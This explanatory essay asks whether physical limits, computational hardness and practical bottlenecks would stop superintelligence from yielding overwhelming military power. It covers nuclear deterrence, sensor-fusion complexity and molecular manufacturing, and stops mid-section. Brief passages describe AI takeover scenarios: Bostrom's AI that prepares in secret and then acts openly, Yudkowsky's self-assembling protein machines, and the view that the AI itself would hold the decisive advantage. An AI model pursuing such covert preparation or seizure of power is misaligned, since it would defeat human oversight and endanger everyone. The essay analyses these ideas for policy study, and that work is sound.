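# Could physical limits and practical bottlenecks stop superintelligence from producing overwhelming military power?

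## What is claimed for superintelligence in war, and what is disputed

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and engineering. Some of those who expect such systems think the first country to own one could complete decades of weapons development in a few years and then overpower any rival, even a nuclear-armed one. The idea has reached governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence may follow soon after AGI.

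Most skeptics accept that AI will matter in war. They doubt that a large supply of good ideas quickly produces overwhelming military power, because prototypes need testing, factories take years to build, armies have to learn to use new equipment, and the enemy reacts.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

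Aschenbrenner extrapolates trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to AGI by about 2027, and expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems arrive about a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research is called an intelligence explosion, and it could turn one country's small lead over another into a large one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*: once AI systems do the research, the quality of a country's best system determines how fast it progresses, so the leading country also advances faster and the gap keeps widening.

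Aschenbrenner imagines the same systems then being used to develop weapons, with billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working day and night to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If the twentieth century had moved at that speed, an army would have gone from horses and trenches to massed tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He also describes an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. The economy might grow by tens of percent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

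Aschenbrenner compares the military lead this would produce with the American-led coalition's lead in the Gulf War of 1991. By his account, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. If a century of progress fits into a decade, each year of lead time (how far the leading country is ahead of its nearest rival) equals ten years of progress in military technology. Two or three years of lead time would then match the coalition's advantage, and a longer lead or a faster pace would exceed it.

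Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of only months might be enough. Six months at that pace would yield only about five years' worth of new weapons, but he argues that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In his view, the superhuman systems might win before any large military build-up by hacking the other side's forces to shut them down, threatening its leaders with small drone swarms, or using engineered pathogens.

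The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument concerns nuclear weapons. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He mentions that wholly new science might do more, such as switching off all the warheads from a distance, but he does not rely on this. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but answers that "no godlike advances are necessary". Much of his argument depends on that claim, and he gives it little support beyond the Gulf War and a 2024 missile attack on Israel that the defenders almost entirely intercepted.

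### Conquistadors and wonder weapons

Two other versions of the claim appeared early in 2025. One is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes superintelligence as a way to fast-track all future military innovation and suggests that a country which alone possessed it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, repeats the phrase.

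Readers were already debating the comparison with the Spanish conquests in 2014, in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One argued that luck could not explain the conquests, because a few hundred men had beaten empires of millions twice. Others pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried and the many local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit local allies too. His reply supports using the conquests to illustrate how a small group might take over a large one, but it weakens them as evidence about technology, since the Spaniards' equipment was only one of several causes. A more important difference for the present question is that the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities, whereas a nuclear-armed state today could destroy an attacker's cities.

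Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, supplied the term "wonder weapons". In a paper of February 2025 they listed the sudden emergence of such weapons first among five national security problems that AGI poses. The following month, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre gave the example of a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy cyberdefences that a single strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate by the same means. Strictly defined, a wonder weapon is a new capability that by itself would let its first owner dominate all rivals. Mitre's example falls short of that, because a country that has lost its cyber forces may still have its missiles, and he speaks only of upsetting the military balance in key theatres. His second problem, a slower "systemic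 shift" in national power, weighs against Aschenbrenner's argument, because Mitre thinks the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first.

### What counts as a decisive advantage

Grace gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Its holder could dominate all rivals, whatever they did. Bostrom was asking about a single AI project rather than a country, and he thought the outcome depended on the gap between the leading project and the next, which widens with a faster take-off and narrows as ideas spread.

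The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since whoever holds the advantage may also have to be safe from every later attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A country with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing in its aims, but could still lose cities. The advantage is overwhelming if the country can also win with negligible harm to itself. Aschenbrenner claims both, since he expects the leader to destroy a rival's military power without serious casualties of its own.

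The same post by Grace includes an early dissent from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a coalition, and that a small group that hoards one falls behind the larger number of people doing research elsewhere. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The objection is weaker for the United States or China, since each starts with a large share of the world's economy, but a leading country would still have to keep its advance from spreading.

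### Why nuclear weapons set the test

Before 1945, an attacker had to defeat an army before reaching the other side's cities, so a country with a larger economy and better weapons could usually protect its own people while threatening everyone else's. Nuclear weapons changed this, because even a state that has lost every battle can use them to destroy its enemy's cities. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons are revolutionary less because of their power than because a state can deliver them onto an enemy's population without defeating its military.

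Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. Its economy is minuscule compared with either, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven boom would not by itself change that. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point about Russia, whose economy he put at a fifteenth the size of America's. The United States can press Russia on many issues, but Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation over those it cares about enough.

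This protection depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that an attacker can expect destruction in return as long as the victim can still retaliate. States therefore hide, harden and move their weapons. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers, while Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

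Lalwani counts three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could launch a disarming first strike, which the older literature calls a "splendid" first strike, to destroy or disable all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. It could cut the command and communications networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the enemy launches. To dominate a nuclear power, a country with superintelligence would have to succeed at one of these or some combination.

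A military advantage can matter without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence fails and the leading state can decide whether its rivals survive. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure would fall under subnuclear dominance. Such dominance would matter a great deal to Taiwan or Ukraine, but only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage.

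### Three questions, and three classes of weapon

People who argue about all this often argue past one another, because the claim runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

*Does physics permit the weapon?* A superintelligence could not build a machine that the laws of nature forbid, and Fearon adds that there are limits on what any computer could predict. Physics and the theory of computation can settle outright whether some weapons or predictions are possible.

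*How fast could anyone discover it, test it and build it?* A weapon can be possible and still arrive too late to matter. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of American submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the state expected at the end of the last Columbia-class submarine's life before that submarine, the twelfth planned, first deployed. Aschenbrenner's century of progress in a decade implies at least a tenfold speedup, and Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling. The OpenAI paper also quotes Microsoft's chief executive on the company's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science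 into 25. That is a goal rather than a measurement, and the paper says that very few measurements of AI's effect on science exist.

The doubts here concern bottlenecks, which are steps, such as a physical test or the construction of a factory, that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Some bottlenecks are human. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well militaries assimilate it, and compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

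A decisive military advantage may require only technology that engineers already understand, built in far larger numbers and at a far lower price. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented states from meeting the requirements of a disarming strike. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his illustrative example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the attacker would have to spend ten times as much as the defender. That reversal requires a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's price. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military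 hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

Which of these questions matters most depends on the weapon. Interceptors, attack drones and radar satellites already exist, so the issue is how many a country can make, how cheaply, and whether a large number can do what a small number cannot. Other weapons break no known law of physics but have never been built, such as Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized saboteurs, or a fleet of tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit, which the United States considered in the 1980s and abandoned over cost. The dispute about these is how long they would take, given how many designs would fail, how much testing the rest would need, and what the enemy would do meanwhile. A device that disabled warheads from across the world, by some means other than hacking or sabotage, would depend on unknown physics,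 as might some of the "unknown unknowns" on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible superweapons. Nobody can rule such things out, or say with much confidence how likely they are or when they might arrive.

### Who holds which view

Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" to mean the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Aschenbrenner is its most explicit advocate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share much of the forecast but recommend a different policy. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to monopolise advanced AI, and want to make the threat of sabotage a stable deterrent.

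Pimpale reaches a similar military conclusion by way of cheap engineering, without needing superintelligence or even progress in robotics.

Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive, because a well-prepared state has too many ways to keep some weapons safe. Winter-Levy and Lalwani tend to agree, with more reservations, and Lalwani grants that a very fast take-off could change this.

Others doubt that progress will be so fast. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might even slow science down, because it could improve predictions from flawed theories enough that researchers keep those theories. Amadori and colleagues describe a wider "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without enabling any one state to prevail over all others.

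Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" accept most of Aschenbrenner's claims about the power of superintelligence but reject his assumption that a government would control it. They think the AI itself would hold the decisive advantage.

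## Limits on prediction and computation

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon complains that people can't discuss policy if they may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Whatever defence a state adopts, someone can answer that a superintelligence would find a way past it. Fearon identifies four limits on what any intelligence could do: physical law, an opponent's private use of randomness, complexity combined with missing information, and collective choice.

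Of the limits on prediction and computation, those on collective choice have the least to do with weapons. Suppose three equal factions in a government must choose between attacking, negotiating and waiting. The first prefers attacking, then negotiating, then waiting. The second prefers negotiating, then waiting, then attacking. The third prefers waiting, then attacking, then negotiating. Two of the three factions prefer attacking to negotiating, two prefer negotiating to waiting, and two prefer waiting to attacking. The majority has no stable preference for any amount of computing to discover, so the outcome depends on who sets the order of the votes. This limits how well anyone could foresee or satisfy a government's wishes, but it does not protect the government's missiles from attack.

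*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 paper by RAND researchers Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, offers a preliminary framework for such limits. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, draws on earlier RAND work to describe limits in computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. How much each limit matters to a military attacker depends on whether a different plan would avoid it.

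### Random choices and missing information

A country could hide ten missile launchers by giving each one 20 shelters of its own and having each crew roll a 20-sided die every night to choose among them. An attacker who fired one warhead at one shelter per launcher would have about one chance in ten trillion of hitting all ten launchers. A superintelligence that studied the crews' habits would have the same odds as anyone else, because those habits do not affect the die rolls.

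Randomness only stops the attacker from working out the launchers' locations from past behaviour. The attacker could still find out where the launchers went by bugging the crews' radios or watching the roads. Or it could fire at all 200 shelters, which requires 20 times as many warheads but no prediction. The defender can respond by hiding its movements better or by building more shelters, and the outcome then depends on secrecy and on the cost-exchange ratio.

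Missing information is harder to overcome. An attacker may need to know how a submarine captain would act after losing contact with the capital, or whether a backup communications channel that nobody has ever used would work. If those facts have left no trace in any data the attacker can collect, even a more intelligent attacker could only estimate the odds.

In Kreps and colleagues, the editors summarise Fearon's case against a disarming first strike in similar terms. The task is extremely complex, nobody can test the attack in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect its networks from the outside world, or keep other means of delivery. The editors call these obstacles "insurmountable", which is stronger than the bounds themselves support, because most of these protections work only if the defender uses them. For example, being able to randomise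 launcher movements doesn't protect a country that parks its launchers in the same garages every night.

### Chaos and the cost of longer forecasts

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Predicting such a system requires measuring its present state, and every measurement contains some error.

Suppose a forecast's error grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every day. After t days, an initial error E has become E × e^t. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance L, which takes ln(L/E) days, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a forecaster needs to know the position of something drifting in the air to within 10 kilometres, and starts by measuring it to within a metre, the forecast lasts ln(10,000), or about 9.2 days. Instruments 1,000 times more precise, which measure to within a millimetre,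 add only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 days, extending the forecast to 16.1 days.

Each further 1,000-fold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by another 6.9 days. Even an error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, would spoil the forecast after 32 days. These figures assume a perfect model of the system and unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence would not change them. Greater intelligence could improve the many forecasts that fall well short of the limit today because the models are poor.

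Chaos may also make people hard to predict. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though they can also behave regularly. It leaves open whether this chaos amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect a person's behaviour. If it does, nobody could forecast exactly what an enemy commander would decide in a crisis several weeks away.

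But the same discussion contains a good reply, which is that plans can succeed without detailed prediction. Human intelligence was enough to take people to the moon and keep them alive in Antarctica, and the planners did not need to forecast the weather a month ahead or simulate every member of the crew. They carried spare supplies, corrected their course and chose plans that would work under many conditions, as a military planner can.

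Measuring again also helps. In the example above, if an attacker takes a new measurement every hour, the error grows by only about 4 percent between measurements. Some purposes require only averages, which can remain predictable even when the details are not. Forecasters can predict that Moscow will be colder in January than in July, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next January. An attacker can also sometimes intervene in a system that it cannot predict. According to a paraphrase quoted by the writer Gwern Branwen, the mathematician John von Neumann expected that people would control all unstable processes.

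### Why some problems are hard for any computer

Chaos limits forecasts because the forecaster lacks information. A problem can also be hard when all the information is available, because finding the answer takes too much computation. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has a complete record of Facebook friendships and must find 300 users who are all friends with one another.

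Checking a proposed group of 300 people is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but finding one is much harder. Even among 1,000 people there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, and a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about eight million years to try them all. The number of possible groups of 300 among all Facebook users is vastly greater.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. It is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Researchers have found tens of thousands of NP problems that are also NP-hard, including Fortnow's friends problem and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest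 route through a list of cities. Either all of these problems have fast algorithms or none does. Most computer scientists believe that none does, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Another of these problems, 3-SAT, is especially important in the theory. It starts with a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition joins three statements about the variables with "or", as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. As with chaos, even an enormous improvement helps only a little, since a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more variables this way in the same time.

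### Geist on sensor data

Geist applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear strategy in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. An attacker planning a disarming first strike has to combine data from satellites, radars, listening devices and other sensors to locate the enemy's weapons. Geist argues that doing this well enough for such a strike is computationally intractable.

An attacker tracking vehicles must decide which detections belong to the same vehicle. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks and photographs them again an hour later. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the trucks in the first picture with those in the second, but mathematicians have had a fast method for finding the best pairing since the 1950s. With a third picture, the general problem becomes NP-hard if the quality of a match depends on a truck's positions in all three pictures together, as it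 does when the attacker is looking for plausible routes. Real tracking involves thousands of pictures, several kinds of sensor, false alarms and vehicles that disappear from view.

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* is a reply to the writer Ramez Naam and others who used computational complexity to argue that AI could never become very powerful. Its main points also apply to Geist's argument.

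Hardness results usually concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly, but most instances that arise in practice may still be easy. Programs that solve 3-SAT and similar problems are routinely used in computer security, and researchers have found the exact shortest route for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same objection, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI.

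This reply is weaker in war than in logistics, because a defender can deliberately make its vehicles computationally harder to track. It can add decoys, drive vehicles close together and swap them under bridges. Gwern himself notes a similar problem with the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is usually fast but can be forced to run slowly by someone who controls the input. Still, the defender needs real trucks and drivers to create this confusion, and it may not know which algorithm it has to defeat. The attacker can also change the algorithm.

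Gwern's second point is that an approximate answer is often good enough. Researchers found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible route, a difference too small to matter to a shipping company.

Small errors matter to an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power. If it has a 99 percent chance of locating and destroying each of 200 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting them all. A nearly right answer may therefore leave the enemy able to destroy a city or two. But the attacker may not need the mathematically best solution to the matching problem, because a crude method may match every truck correctly if the photographs are clear. If they are ambiguous, even the best match may be wrong.

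The third reply is that small advantages compound. Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that this assumes a fixed supply of computers, which a capable AI could enlarge, and that slightly better performance on many tasks can add up to a large difference in results. An advantage that grows by 1 percent a week reaches 68 percent in a year. Compounding could widen a lead in research or production, but it would help less in a single surprise attack, where the attacker has no time to accumulate gains and small chances of failure add up.

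### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Arguments from computational hardness rest on unproven assumptions. One of the most widely used was found to be false in October 2026, as Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one that is much faster than exponential. For example, an algorithm that took 2 to the power √n steps for n variables would need about 1,000 steps for 100 variables, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for trying every setting. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi in 1999, would rule out such an algorithm. It holds that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version holds that, as the conditions are allowed to include more variables, no algorithm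 can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had found an algorithm that beats this bound, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n), which refutes both versions of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also with a proof in Lean. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies' algorithms can count the solutions as well as determine whether one exists.

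Many other results had relied on the hypothesis. Researchers had used it to show that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network takes exponential time, and that the obvious way of searching for a group of a given size is close to the best possible. The stronger version implied that certain searches through long lists of data can't be done much faster than by comparing every pair. Fortnow points out that these conclusions may still be true, but the argument for them no longer holds.

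Results that assume only that P and NP differ are unaffected. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up solving the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best exact methods for it still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

The discovery also does not give an attacker a faster way to analyse sensor data. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

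AI has strengthened some hardness arguments too. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that for certain systems of simple equations, finding a solution that satisfies just 1 percent of the equations is NP-hard, even when some solution satisfies 99 percent. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is NP-hard. This limits the reply that approximate answers suffice, although these results also concern the worst case.

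If "intractable" has its usual meaning, that no fast algorithm solves every case, Geist's claim follows from NP-hardness and the assumption that P and NP differ. It does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The stronger claim that the time needed to fuse the data must grow exponentially with the number of targets would require something like that refuted hypothesis or a new argument.

The remaining assumption, that P does not equal NP, is still unproven. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's results brought the question closer to an answer, and he does not expect people or machines to produce a proof in his lifetime. A reader of his blog objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that nobody can be confident about what centuries of work would settle. After October 2026, that is a fair objection. But settling the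 question might change little in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing programs solve nearly every problem that anyone cares about.

### Changing the task

An attacker can use more sensors to avoid having to solve the hard problem that a theorem describes. If the attacker photographs the 20 trucks once an hour, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of its last position, and the paths of many trucks will cross, so it is hard to match trucks between photographs. With a photograph every ten seconds, the truck moves less than 170 metres between pictures. Usually only one dot could be the same truck, and following it takes almost no computation. The extra photographs also remove most of the need to predict where the driver will go.

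Gwern gives civilian examples of the same approach. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, so its owners put barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for weaker vision.

Codes are a harder case for this argument because their designers choose problems that are hard for nearly every key, not just in the worst case. The investment firm Pebblebed cites cryptography as evidence that hard problems can confine any intelligence, and expects AI to run into enough naturally occurring hard problems to confine it. Cryptography also depends on unproved assumptions, and Aaronson reports hearing that AI companies have begun discreetly testing whether their newest models can break important codes. Even an unbreakable code protects only the message. Gwern writes that instead of breaking codes, the National Security Agency stole keys, tapped cables, tampered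 with computers in the post and put back doors into software. An attacker might also be able to block an enemy's launch order without being able to forge one.

After such changes, the remaining limits are mostly on information. If two identical trucks enter a tunnel and come out an hour later, no amount of computing can show which is which unless a sensor was inside. If a launcher picks a new direction at random after the attacker's last look, it may be up to 30 kilometres away by the time a warhead with a half-hour flight arrives. The attacker could shorten that delay with closer weapons or guide the warhead in flight, but signals and missiles still take time to travel. The attacker also cannot be certain how an untested attack would perform against systems it has never seen.

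Fearon's bounds therefore show that a superintelligence could not foresee everything, but they are much weaker evidence that nuclear weapons will stay safe from attack. A submarine commander can make the boat's position impossible to predict by rolling dice to choose a course, but an enemy with good enough sensors could still find the boat.

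## Machines that physics permits but nobody can build

Known physics leaves much more room for improvement in some machines than in others. The best gas-fired power stations already turn more than 60 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so even a superintelligence could not double their output from the same fuel. Computers could improve far more. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of a 2025 book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the speeds of neurons and transistors. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to match one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

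A superintelligence would still need machines to act on the world. The boldest claims about such machines concern molecular manufacturing, the use of tiny devices to build products atom by atom or molecule by molecule. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). In an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler wrote that failing to develop the technology would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

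Bostrom and Yudkowsky both drew on molecular manufacturing to describe how an AI might quickly take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from Katja Grace's reading group, summarises Bostrom's scenario: the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. An AI with molecular factories could act without relying on anyone else's industry. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering proteins by mail that would assemble themselves into simple molecular machines, which would then build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could work out how proteins fold. AI systems have since become good at predicting protein shapes, but no molecular factory has followed, though Yudkowsky had a far more capable AI in mind.

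### Drexler's nanofactory

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let heat knock them together until the right parts meet. Drexler proposed attaching a reactive molecule to a tiny mechanical arm and pressing it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, a process he called mechanosynthesis. The molecule reacts at that spot because the arm never brings it near any other. Conveyors would carry the resulting parts to larger arms, which would join them into larger parts, and this would repeat until the products were big enough to see. The whole factory, which would contain no living cells or swarms of roaming robots, might fit on a desk, and one of its products could be another factory.

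Drexler claimed that each arm could carry out about a million steps a second and make errors as rarely as a computer's digital switches. Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel short distances. An arm a millionth the length of another, moving at the same speed, finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. A kilogram of such machinery could therefore produce far more per hour than a kilogram of ordinary machinery.

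A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it, so assembling it in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms. Nobody could make that many one at a time, which is why Drexler's factories must be able to build more factories.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but he thought Drexler's machines were impossible. He argued in 2001 that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom around the reaction site, and that each of those atoms would need its own manipulator. Manipulators are made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to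 a manipulator might not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to position the molecules. Enzymes already do precise chemistry without a separate finger for each atom, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. His reply answers the argument about fingers, because that argument applied to a machine nobody was trying to build.

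Smalley then changed his objection. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and the chemistry of life cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler meant to work with dry surfaces in a vacuum, he would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together would cause some reaction, but usually the wrong one. Drexler answered that engineers could choose other molecules, positions or products until they found a combination that worked. Smalley expected the reliable combinations to make "a very, very short list".

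This second objection was much better than the first. Neither man could settle it by argument, because only experiments can show how long that list is, and in 2003 almost nobody had done them.

### What a calculation can show

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council assessed Drexler's arguments in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee accepted that the arguments used established science but found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such factories would eventually reach.

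The committee's most useful point was that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but this "does not tell one how to build it". Building Drexler's parts might be easy with the right tools, but those tools would have to be built first, and nobody had a way to build them.

The committee compared Drexler's work to two other bodies of theory about machines that nobody could yet make. One was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which preceded the first satellite by 54 years. The other was a set of studies of the space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit that would need a carbon material much stronger than any that manufacturers can produce in bulk. Nobody has built a space elevator yet. The physics was sound in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from it which machine would be built.

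A calculation can sometimes nearly settle whether a weapon is practical, as it does for antimatter. Antimatter breaks no law of physics, and laboratories make small amounts of it. When one gram meets one gram of ordinary matter, the two annihilate and release about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. But there is no natural supply to mine, and making a gram of antimatter also creates a gram of matter, so it takes at least as much energy as the annihilation releases. That is 50 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $5 million at ten cents each if the process wasted nothing. At an efficiency of one part in a billion, which is higher than real accelerators achieve, making one gram would take about 300 years of the world's present energy use.

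A superintelligence might produce antimatter more efficiently, but it could not get below the minimum energy required. Even a billionfold improvement would only make antimatter an expensive way to store energy, while uranium already contains its energy when it is mined. Antimatter is therefore hopeless as a practical weapon for any country that can already build nuclear weapons.

Nobody has found a comparable calculation against molecular manufacturing. In the LessWrong discussion *For FAI*, one commenter points to life as proof that physics allows molecular machines that assemble themselves. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks all such machines are impossible, but it does not answer Smalley's objection, because life works in water and with a limited set of materials. Another commenter complains that medical advances Drexler predicted in the 1980s never arrived, which counts against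 his timetable more than his physics.

### Where the laboratories stand

Most atom-by-atom construction uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. The tip can also push atoms across the surface, and researchers have automated this well enough to make patterns that took many thousands of steps. Building upwards is harder because the tip has to deposit atoms one at a time.

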